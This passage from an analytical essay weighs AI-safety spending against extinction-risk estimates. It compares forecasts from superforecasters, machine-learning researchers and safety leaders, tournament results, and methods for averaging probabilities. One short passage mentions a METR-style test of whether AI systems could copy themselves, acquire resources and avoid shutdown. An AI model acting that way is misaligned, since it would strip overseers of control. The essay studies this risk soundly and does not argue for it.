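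They call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, mention that machine-learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording, and concede that the worst danger from AI may be more than a decade away. They argue that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because it often suffices that a risk exceeds some low value. For pandemics they have a second defence, based on a historical record that has no equivalent for AI. Diseases as bad as COVID-19 arrive about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if no engineered pathogen ever killed billions.

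If the official replaces Ord's 10% estimate for AI with the superforecasters' 0.38%, the combined ten-year risk falls from 1.85% to about 0.85%. If the package still removes the same fraction of the risk, its benefits on the conservative assumptions fall to about $300 billion, less than it costs. Starting from the best guess of a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits would still be about $1.5 trillion.

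AI also accounts for very little of the money. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for pandemic measures. A good benefit-cost ratio for the whole package is therefore weak evidence about its AI part. On the conservative values, the $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. That is 1/680 of the ten-year AI risk implied by Ord's 10%, and 1/33 of the superforecasters' 0.05%. The superforecasters' figure is for extinction, and they would presumably give a higher one for a disaster that kills 5 billion people.

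### How much risk a dollar removes

The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. A reduction of 0.1 points is about 5% of their whole ten-year risk, and 0.5 points is 27%. That is a lot to accept without evidence, even though 1 in 1,000 sounds modest.

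Jones marked the same gap in slides from August 2025, with the line "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

One reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten), a forum post about Jones's paper, raised a more worrying version of the question. The reader pointed out that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse each other of increasing it, and feared that spending $100 billion a year could do harm on balance. If a programme does raise the risk, a higher estimated probability of catastrophe doesn't justify funding it.

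Simulations can't settle the matter either, because the risk reductions in Gan's model follow from assumptions about how safety knowledge lowers the danger. Gan does find that, among the simple rules tested, a regulator loses little by committing resources before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

In the 2020 survey, safety researchers' median estimate of the risk was 15 percentage points higher for a world with less safety work, which implies that their own work is extremely effective. A reduction of that size would be worth $510 trillion to the United States. According to Ord, the world was then spending between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI. The work was worth far more than it cost even if these researchers overestimated their effect a thousandfold, but nobody can check their estimate.

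Funders can count people and projects. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant that the charity, then called Open Philanthropy, made in 2019 to a summer programme that became MATS, which trains safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. Later cohorts have had around 100, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that money can create safety researchers, but the official still has to guess how much each one lowers the chance of extinction.

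A shortage of people may also limit what more money can achieve. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers. Coefficient Giving names both funding and talent as the main bottlenecks in technical safety work, so extra grants should still help, but perhaps not in proportion to their size.

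Shulman and Thornley expect the first dollars to achieve the most, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. This favours a programme that starts when total spending is small.

### What the world spends now

The best available tally of philanthropic giving is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in 2026. Its rows add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion (about 0.006% of American GDP) for 2026. The compiler warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another.

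More than half of the 2026 figure is an expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, up from $400 million in 2025. In March 2026 its chief executive wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. If that giving stayed at $400 million, the 2026 total would be nearer $1.2 billion. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical safety research, the narrowest category, in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

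Governments and AI companies add an unknown amount. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS tried to estimate what every organisation in the field spends, and explained in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) why the total is hard to work out. Some organisations pass on other funders' grants, and others spend only part of their budget on AI, such as a scholarship programme that devotes perhaps 10–25% of its effort to AI.

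Even a rough total shows that the often repeated figure of just over $100 million a year is out of date. Impatient_Longtermist used that figure for 2024 and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. That multiple also relies on Jones's budgets as published, which count only one year's cost.

The increase from 2025 to 2026, about $1.2 billion if the forecasts hold, passes the American test if it prevents 120 American deaths on average. The table shows what a further $1 billion would be worth, using each group's ten-year risk of extinction. The first column of values uses Jones's figure for effectiveness. The other two assume that each dollar spent on AI safety removes the same fraction of AI risk as each dollar of Shulman and Thornley's package removes of the combined risk, first using their minimum reduction of 0.1 percentage points and then their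 best guess of 0.5. Values above $1 billion pass the test.

| Source of the risk | Ten-year risk | Jones | Shulman and Thornley, minimum | Shulman and Thornley, best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, their own dates | 0.009% | $4 million | $41 million | $210 million |
| XPT superforecasters, constant hazard | 0.05% | $21 million | $240 million | $1.2 billion |
| Machine-learning researchers (2023), constant hazard | 0.17% | $69 million | $780 million | $3.9 billion |
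| XPT AI experts, constant hazard | 0.41% | $170 million | $1.9 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Safety leaders, constant hazard | 0.87% | $350 million | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| Safety leaders, their own dates | 3.1% | $1.3 billion | $14 billion | $72 billion |

With Jones's effectiveness figure, more spending passes only for the safety leaders, and only if the danger comes as early as they expect. With Shulman and Thornley's minimum, it also passes for the XPT experts and falls a little short for the machine-learning researchers. With the best guess, it passes in every row except the first. Values in the last column are about 56 times those in the Jones column. With a constant hazard for both groups, the safety leaders' values are 17 times the superforecasters'. So an official with a billion dollars to spend would learn more from good evidence on what the programme achieves than from settling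 which of those two groups to believe.

The programme does better with the groups' original answers, before they are converted to ten years and disempowerment is removed. It then passes in all three columns with the 5% and 25% answers, and in the last two with the 0.38% answer.

A philanthropic funder faces a harder test than a government, because its money could save lives elsewhere for much less than $10 million each. Another reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post noted that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion would save 200,000 people. To save as many on average across a world population of about 8 billion, a safety programme must lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000, which is 85 times the reduction that satisfies the American test. The programme would have to remove one part in 10,000 of a 25% risk, but about one part in 150 of a 0.38%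 risk. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers in the terms they already use, not ranking charities. That is a fair answer for a finance ministry, but a donor who can fund either still has to make the comparison. The donor may also want to count future generations, which would favour the safety programme.

### What asteroid defence implies

Chevalier doubts that governments value protection from extinction at anything like VSL rates, and cites asteroid defence as evidence. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier estimates that without any defence, the yearly chance of an asteroid fatal to all or a substantial part of the United States is about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the American programme has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million. For a population of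 340 million, this saves about 4,100 expected lives, at a cost that Chevalier generously puts at $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method gives for someone who is ten years older when the danger comes.

This estimate could be too low or too high. About two-fifths of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids, which would destroy a city rather than the whole population. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. But Chevalier believes that the programme has halved the risk permanently, and counting the benefit in later decades would lower the value. Neither change brings the value close to $7.5 million.

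The public doesn't seem to object to asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA shouldn't do it. Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough against a very unlikely event. This is even harder to judge for AI, where the probability is in dispute.

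At $0.75 million a life, removing one ten-thousandth of a 0.38% risk is worth about $97 million instead of $1.3 billion. But the asteroid budget shows only what Congress chose to spend, which may not have been the right amount. Chevalier accepts this and says Jones's figures may be the correct benchmark if extinction is as bad as the sum of the deaths.

The VSL, which is estimated from wages, is a better guide than asteroid budgets to how much people value their safety, even though both reflect behaviour. A worker who turns down a dangerous job keeps the whole benefit of being safer, while someone who campaigns for asteroid defence bears the effort and shares the benefit with everyone else. Shulman and Thornley argue that politicians have little incentive to take up the cause either. Low spending is therefore to be expected even if every voter valued their life at $10 million. The asteroid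 figure is better used to forecast what a legislature will approve.

The same problem exists between countries. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, roughly in line with its lower VSL, and that other countries spend almost nothing. With AI, Chevalier worries less about free-riding than about other countries speeding up their development to capture the economic gains if the United States slowed its own. The official would then have to subtract the risk added by their response from the programme's reduction in risk before applying the test.

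If countries shared the cost, more programmes would pass. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so if other countries' VSLs are proportional to their incomes, the worldwide benefit is about four times the American benefit. At a risk of 0.38%, a programme as effective as Jones's average dollar would then return about 60 cents on the dollar and still fail, but one twice as effective would pass.

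## The case for relying on each group

A safety programme can pass the break-even test on the safety leaders' estimate and fail it on the superforecasters', so the official has to decide which group to believe. Matt Clancy faced the same choice in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of science against the danger of biological catastrophe. Clancy treats the XPT's forecasts as the gold standard for that danger but warns that they may be wrong. The study's results depend heavily on whether it uses the superforecasters' or the experts' forecasts.

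In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, which group deserves more trust. Karger gave reasons for doubting both and added that the true figure may not lie between their estimates.

### Superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers online and put the 2% who consistently did best into teams. These teams competed against more than 25,000 forecasters and beat even the intelligence agency's own analysts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the error scores of the combined forecasts as 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary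 participants.

The best reason to use the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is their forecasting record, which no other group can match. They also pay close attention to base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Few of them earn a living from AI or from warning about it, so they lose little by changing their minds in either direction.

But the record comes from narrow, clearly defined questions that resolved within months or a few years. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the right answer is between 20% and 80%, far above 0.38%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on forecasting with AI, notes that skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. It also notes that experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, so the official can't simply rely on experts instead.

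Forecasting skill may carry over badly to AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts, superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual scores were close to the highest that either group had thought possible.

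### How the tournament's first forecasts turned out

The XPT allows a direct comparison, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. These questions cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

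| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

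Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be close to decisive if the outcomes were independent. But all four probably reflect the same surprise, how quickly language models improved. If they count as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

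The experts were also more optimistic about technology on two climate questions, and there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because they expect fast change in general and AI happened to change fast, and two climate questions are too few to tell which.

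Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field had nearly identical accuracy. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

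Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But the no-change formula also gives extinction a probability of zero, a forecast that would be correct every year until extinction happened.

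The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An official who hoped to find the best short-term forecasters and copy their estimate of AI risk would therefore get almost no guidance from these results. However, 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which pushes correlations towards zero, so there may still be a modest link that can't be detected in this data.

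Karger had predicted in 2024 that the results would be muddled, with the experts perhaps ahead on AI because it was moving quickly. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### What the groups have forecast since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems before the institute had published the forecasts.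 One reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved 3 of those 5, so the jump was smaller than it looks.

In that survey the two groups agreed on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected about as much progress as the experts. The table gives the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey from April and May.

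| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year AGI arrives, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Task lengths are the time a human expert would need, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The longest task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed METR measured just over 3 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, both groups had probably underestimated progress again.

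The superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the experts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members rated the impact they expect AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Good forecasters are willing to update, so this suggests the superforecasters are skilled, but it is also a reason not to use the figure they gave in 2022.

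That figure depended on a forecast of slow progress, in which AGI was only 13% likely by 2070. The superforecasters gave a 1% risk of extinction if AGI arrived by then, and multiplying the two gives 0.13%. The 2026 medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 and at most 80% by 2070. If the 1% risk still held, the product would be between 0.4% and 0.8%, or three to six times as high. This comparison is rough because the two surveys define AGI differently and the panel may not contain the same people. Still, an official who uses 0.38% as the superforecasters' current estimate is relying on a timetable that superforecasters no longer seem to expect.

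### Machine-learning researchers

These researchers know how AI systems work, and AI Impacts invited them because they had published papers, regardless of their views on risk. Their careers depend on AI's success. If that biases them at all, it should make them understate the danger, so a median of 5% or 10% from this group is harder to dismiss than the same figure from people who campaign about the risk.

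The size of the sample is of limited help because the answers also depend on how the question is worded. The standard error of the mean answer to the general question is less than one percentage point, but changing the wording moved the mean by more than three. With ten times as many respondents, the official would have a more precise estimate of the mean for one wording but still wouldn't know which wording to use.

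Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. Yet respondents put a 50% chance of full automation more than sixty years later for occupations than for tasks. Some may have read one question as asking what is feasible and the other as asking what employers will do. Even so, people with settled views about the future would probably have given closer answers.

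A researcher can know how to train a model without knowing how governments and companies will react to a dangerous one, and few of these respondents have had much practice at forecasting. The experts did better on the XPT's AI questions, which is some evidence that technical knowledge makes up for these weaknesses. But those experts had agreed to spend months researching and revising their forecasts, and the median survey respondent may not be as careful.

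The survey's sensitivity to wording matters more than non-response, because using an estimate of 10% instead of 2% raises the optimal budget from zero to 15.8% of GDP when every year's cost is counted. The non-response biases that AI Impacts could measure were modest, though nobody knows what the people who ignored the invitation think.

### Safety researchers

Safety researchers have spent more time studying AI risk than anyone else. Many have worked for years on how AI systems might come to pursue the wrong goals and whether people could stop them. In most fields, an official would ask the specialists first.

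However, people who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, and this could explain why safety researchers give higher estimates. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of the machine-learning researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. If only the people who gave 10% or more considered the danger serious enough to work on, their median would be about 25%, which is also the safety leaders' median. Self-selection alone could therefore produce the entire difference between the two groups, even if safety researchers had learned nothing from their work. The close match is partly luck, because the two surveys asked different questions.

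Defenders of the safety researchers can reply that sceptics are self-selected too. Someone who considers the danger negligible won't spend a career on it, and so never does the reading that might change their mind. Karger saw this when recruiting for the XPT. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and had better things to do. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather reduce the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them. If so, the tournament missed people at both extremes, and the real gap between the groups is wider than the 0.38% and 3% it reported. Karger is less concerned about the missing experts, since the tournament's expert estimates were similar to those in earlier surveys.

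Choosing a field because the evidence for its importance is convincing isn't a bias. A doctor may study a disease because it really is dangerous. The official can't tell from a median forecast whether good evidence or a gloomy temperament brought people into AI safety, but researchers can test whether sceptics would worry more if they studied the subject. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid for such a study with money from Open Philanthropy.

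### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI risk and eleven sceptics who strongly disagreed with them, and had them work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, argued online and by video, and tried to identify events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

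The sceptics and the worried group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

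Eighty hours of study barely changed the sceptics' views, which is evidence against the idea that they are unworried only because they haven't studied the risk. The groups could also summarise each other's arguments well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Eighty hours is still much less than a career of study, and the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so it may have picked those least likely to change their minds. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

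The two groups agreed about how capable AI will become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

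Part of the gap comes from the demanding definition of catastrophe. For an event that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the worried group's was 32%, which reduces the ratio between the groups from about 170 to 32. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low wellbeing. But this agreement doesn't help an official who bases the budget on the VSL, because that budget gives no weight to a disaster in 2450, which would kill nobody alive today.

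The project also weakens the claim that superforecasters respect base rates and safety researchers don't, because both groups reasoned from past cases. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They disagreed about which cases resemble advanced AI.

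The sceptics put less trust in arguments with many logical steps. One reader suggested that the worried group has to use such arguments because it is predicting a break with history. Another agreed, but answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when they are necessary. The second reader also thought that safety researchers have more at stake, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1% to 2% without losing much. A third responded that several of the worried participants had forecasting records at least as good as the sceptics'. If so, forecasting records are not a reason to favour the sceptics, at least in this project.

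### How much nearer events could settle

Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would narrow the gap even less.

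The figure is so small mainly because the sceptics gave this finding only about a 1% chance. If METR did find such abilities, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

Raising the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1% would barely narrow the gap of more than 20 percentage points between the groups, but it would make a programme ten times as valuable, because its value is proportional to the probability. If the estimates are treated as risks of extinction, the $1 billion programme that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk is worth $340 million to the United States at 0.1% and $3.4 billion at 1%. A single finding by METR would therefore make the programme worth its cost on the sceptics' estimate, even though the two groups would still disagree almost as much as before. Some sceptics already regarded their low figures as worrying. One saw no reason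 for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.

Other questions mattered to only one group. The worried participants would respond most to news about alignment research, and would also change their estimates substantially if two major powers went to war for at least a year. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. Participants in both groups also expected to be influenced by whether others in their own group changed their minds. They may rely on these peers to interpret new evidence, or they may simply conform.

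### Asking for very small probabilities

All these groups may be bad at expressing small chances as percentages. In an experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, examples of unlikely events sharply lowered the public's estimates. The tournament's organisers asked several hundred members of the public, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, for the same extinction forecasts that the superforecasters and experts had given. Their median forecast was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

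After the same people saw a list of eight to ten unlikely events with their probabilities, their median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

In a follow-up, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list and found that several people had been choosing the lowest number on offer. These people may have meant only "very unlikely" by 1 in 30 million, so the second answer isn't obviously better than the first. The experiment shows that the public's 2% doesn't reflect a stable belief, but it doesn't establish what the number should have been.

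Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000. One example proves little about how comparisons affect estimates in general.

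Karger had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or domain experts. Superforecasters might be steadier because they have more practice with probabilities, although most of that practice was with much likelier events. If they proved as sensitive as the public, their 0.38% would be no more reliable than the public's 2%. Early results from a few hundred people in a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate answers for rare events. For now, the public's first answer is a reason for caution, because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. People can evidently give a plausible-looking estimate of extinction risk without forecasting skill or knowledge of AI.

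### An event that has never happened

Forecasters earn a track record by making many forecasts and finding out how often they were right. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them, and survival to 2100 would be only slight evidence for a 0.4% forecast over a 3% one.

The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause extinction by 2100, and the XPT's AI experts gave 97%. Survival is about 1.03 times as likely if the superforecasters are right as it is if the experts are. Someone who trusted the two groups equally today would give the superforecasters a weight of 50.7% if humanity survived to 2100. It would take about 112 independent periods of that length, all without extinction, to favour the superforecasters over the experts by 20 to 1.

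The organisers couldn't reward accuracy on these questions either. They set money aside to pay participants in 2024 and 2030 for good short-term forecasts. On the long-term questions, they paid participants to predict what superforecasters and other experts would say, and separately asked for participants' own opinions without paying for accuracy. The headline figures, including the 0.38% and the 3%, come from these unpaid opinions.

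Researchers can still test parts of a forecast. Karger proposes starting with events that have good records, such as deaths from lightning this year, and moving to harder ones, such as deaths from lightning fifty years from now, to see how accuracy declines as the past becomes a poorer guide. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked every few months, and so far both groups have underestimated the pace of progress. But in 2023 the sceptics and the worried experts were only two percentage points apart on whether powerful AI would arrive this century. They disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards, and no forecaster has an accuracy score for predictions of that kind.

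## Setting one budget when the groups disagree

No group's record is good enough for the official to ignore the others, so the official has to combine their estimates. The widest gap is between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25%. Suppose the official trusts both groups equally and, for simplicity, treats their unadjusted estimates as ten-year risks.

The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two probabilities, or 12.7%. For the geometric mean of odds, the official converts each probability to odds (0.0038 and 0.333), multiplies them, takes the square root (0.0357) and converts the result back to a probability, 3.4%. When every year's cost is counted, a risk of 12.7% supports a budget of 18.4% of GDP, and a risk of 3.4% supports 4.2%. Averaging lets the official avoid choosing between the groups, but the choice of average changes the budget by a factor of more than four.

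### Which average to use

The geometric mean is sensitive to very low forecasts. If the superforecasters' estimate were a hundred times lower, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 12.7% to 12.5%, while the geometric mean would fall from 3.4% to about 0.35%. This is useful when the low forecaster knows something the other doesn't. The geometric mean was also slightly more accurate on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with an average squared error of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean.

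The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the official combines the estimates before or after new evidence is taken into account. Suppose both groups agree that a test result is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Each group then multiplies its odds by ten, and the geometric mean comes to 26% in either order. The arithmetic mean comes to 59% if the official combines the estimates first and 40% if the groups update first. Both orders give 59% if the official also shifts trust towards the safety leaders, who found the result less surprising. Someone who uses the arithmetic mean therefore has to revise the weights as evidence comes in.

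The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean with an example. Two experts put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%, and a listener doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the listener's probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which is too low.

A single forecast of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, however many other forecasts there are, and seven participants in the XPT put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Few officials would abandon a safety programme because one forecaster in a hundred thought extinction was impossible.

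Part of the disagreement about averages is about whether forecasters have the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two experts each see one toss come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the combined answer should also be 2/3. If they saw different tosses, their combined evidence is two heads, so the answer should be 3/4. Forecasters who pool separate evidence therefore often "extremize", or move the combined probability further from 50%.

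Extremizing often improves forecasts. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the arithmetic mean is, on average, not extreme enough, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm. For AI risk, though, it would be a mistake. Raising the odds behind the 3.4% to the power of 1.7 lowers the probability to 0.34%, below both groups' own estimates. That could be right only if each group had separate reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. But the safety leaders' 25% is presumably much higher than their starting point for human extinction, so their evidence made extinction seem more likely. The XPT's superforecasters and experts also spent four months reading each other's arguments, so they have little separate evidence to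 combine.

The arithmetic mean is the better choice for a budget because the official doesn't know which group reasons correctly about an unprecedented event, and the expected number of deaths is proportional to the probability. The geometric mean makes more sense within a group of forecasters who share a method but know different things, such as the superforecasters.

The weights matter at least as much as the type of average, and equal weights are only a starting point for someone with no reason to favour either group. The optimal budget is zero unless the combined risk exceeds 2.4%. With the arithmetic mean, any weight above about 8% on the safety leaders is enough to pass that threshold, so even someone who distrusts them and gives them a weight of only 10% ends up with a positive budget. With the geometric mean, the weight must exceed about 41%. The arithmetic mean is easy to abuse,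 because a group could pull it up by raising its estimate from 25% to 90%, however weak its reasons. The official should therefore settle the weights before seeing the estimates.

A median avoids that kind of manipulation, but it discards the information a budget depends on most. The median of 0.38%, 5% and 25% is 5%, which supports a budget of 8.3% of GDP. If the safety leaders doubled their estimate to 50%, the median would not change, while the mean would rise from 10.1% to 18.5%. Each group's figure is itself a median. The mean answer was 16.2% among the machine-learning researchers and 34% among the safety leaders, and an official who thinks that any of these respondents might be right should start from the means. Careless answers of 90% also raise a mean, so it is sensible to check how far the result falls without the few highest answers.

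### The mean risk, not the mean budget

The official could also work out a budget for each group and average the budgets. In Jones's model, this is the wrong order. With every year's cost counted, the planner maximises:

10 · u(c) + βV − δ0 · [(1 − φ) + φ · exp(−αNx)] · βV

The baseline risk δ0 appears once, as a multiplier, so if the planner is unsure only about δ0, expected wellbeing at any level of spending depends only on the mean of δ0. A risk known to be 12.7% and a risk equally likely to be 0.38% or 25% therefore lead to the same budget, 18.4% of GDP.

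The two groups' budgets are zero and 25.5%, which average about 12.8%. If each group is equally likely to be right, spending 18.4% benefits each person, on average, by the equivalent of 3.3 years of consumption. Spending 12.8% gives 3.1 years, and spending 4.2%, the budget that follows from the geometric mean, gives 1.5. Compared with spending 18.4%, averaging the budgets costs about $13,000 per person, and using the geometric mean costs about $100,000.

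Averaging budgets can also lead to too much spending. If the two estimates were 0.38% and 4%, the separate budgets would be zero and 5.8% of GDP, which average 2.9%. But the mean risk is 2.2%, which is below the threshold, so the planner should spend nothing.

All this assumes that the groups differ only about the baseline risk. They probably also disagree about how much of it spending can remove, and the planner then needs the mean of the mitigable risk, φ · δ0. Suppose the superforecasters think 50% of their 0.38% risk is mitigable, while the safety leaders think only 5% of their 25% is. The mean mitigable risk is then 0.72%. At Jones's usual share of 50%, that is equivalent to a baseline risk of 1.4%, and the optimal budget falls from 18.4% of GDP to zero.

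The budgets also shrink if the official first converts each group's answers to a probability of extinction within ten years. Using each group's own dates, that probability is about 0.009% for the superforecasters and 3.1% for the safety leaders, with a mean of 1.6%. The optimal budget is then zero unless the safety leaders get more than about three-quarters of the weight.

### What Jones's simulations average

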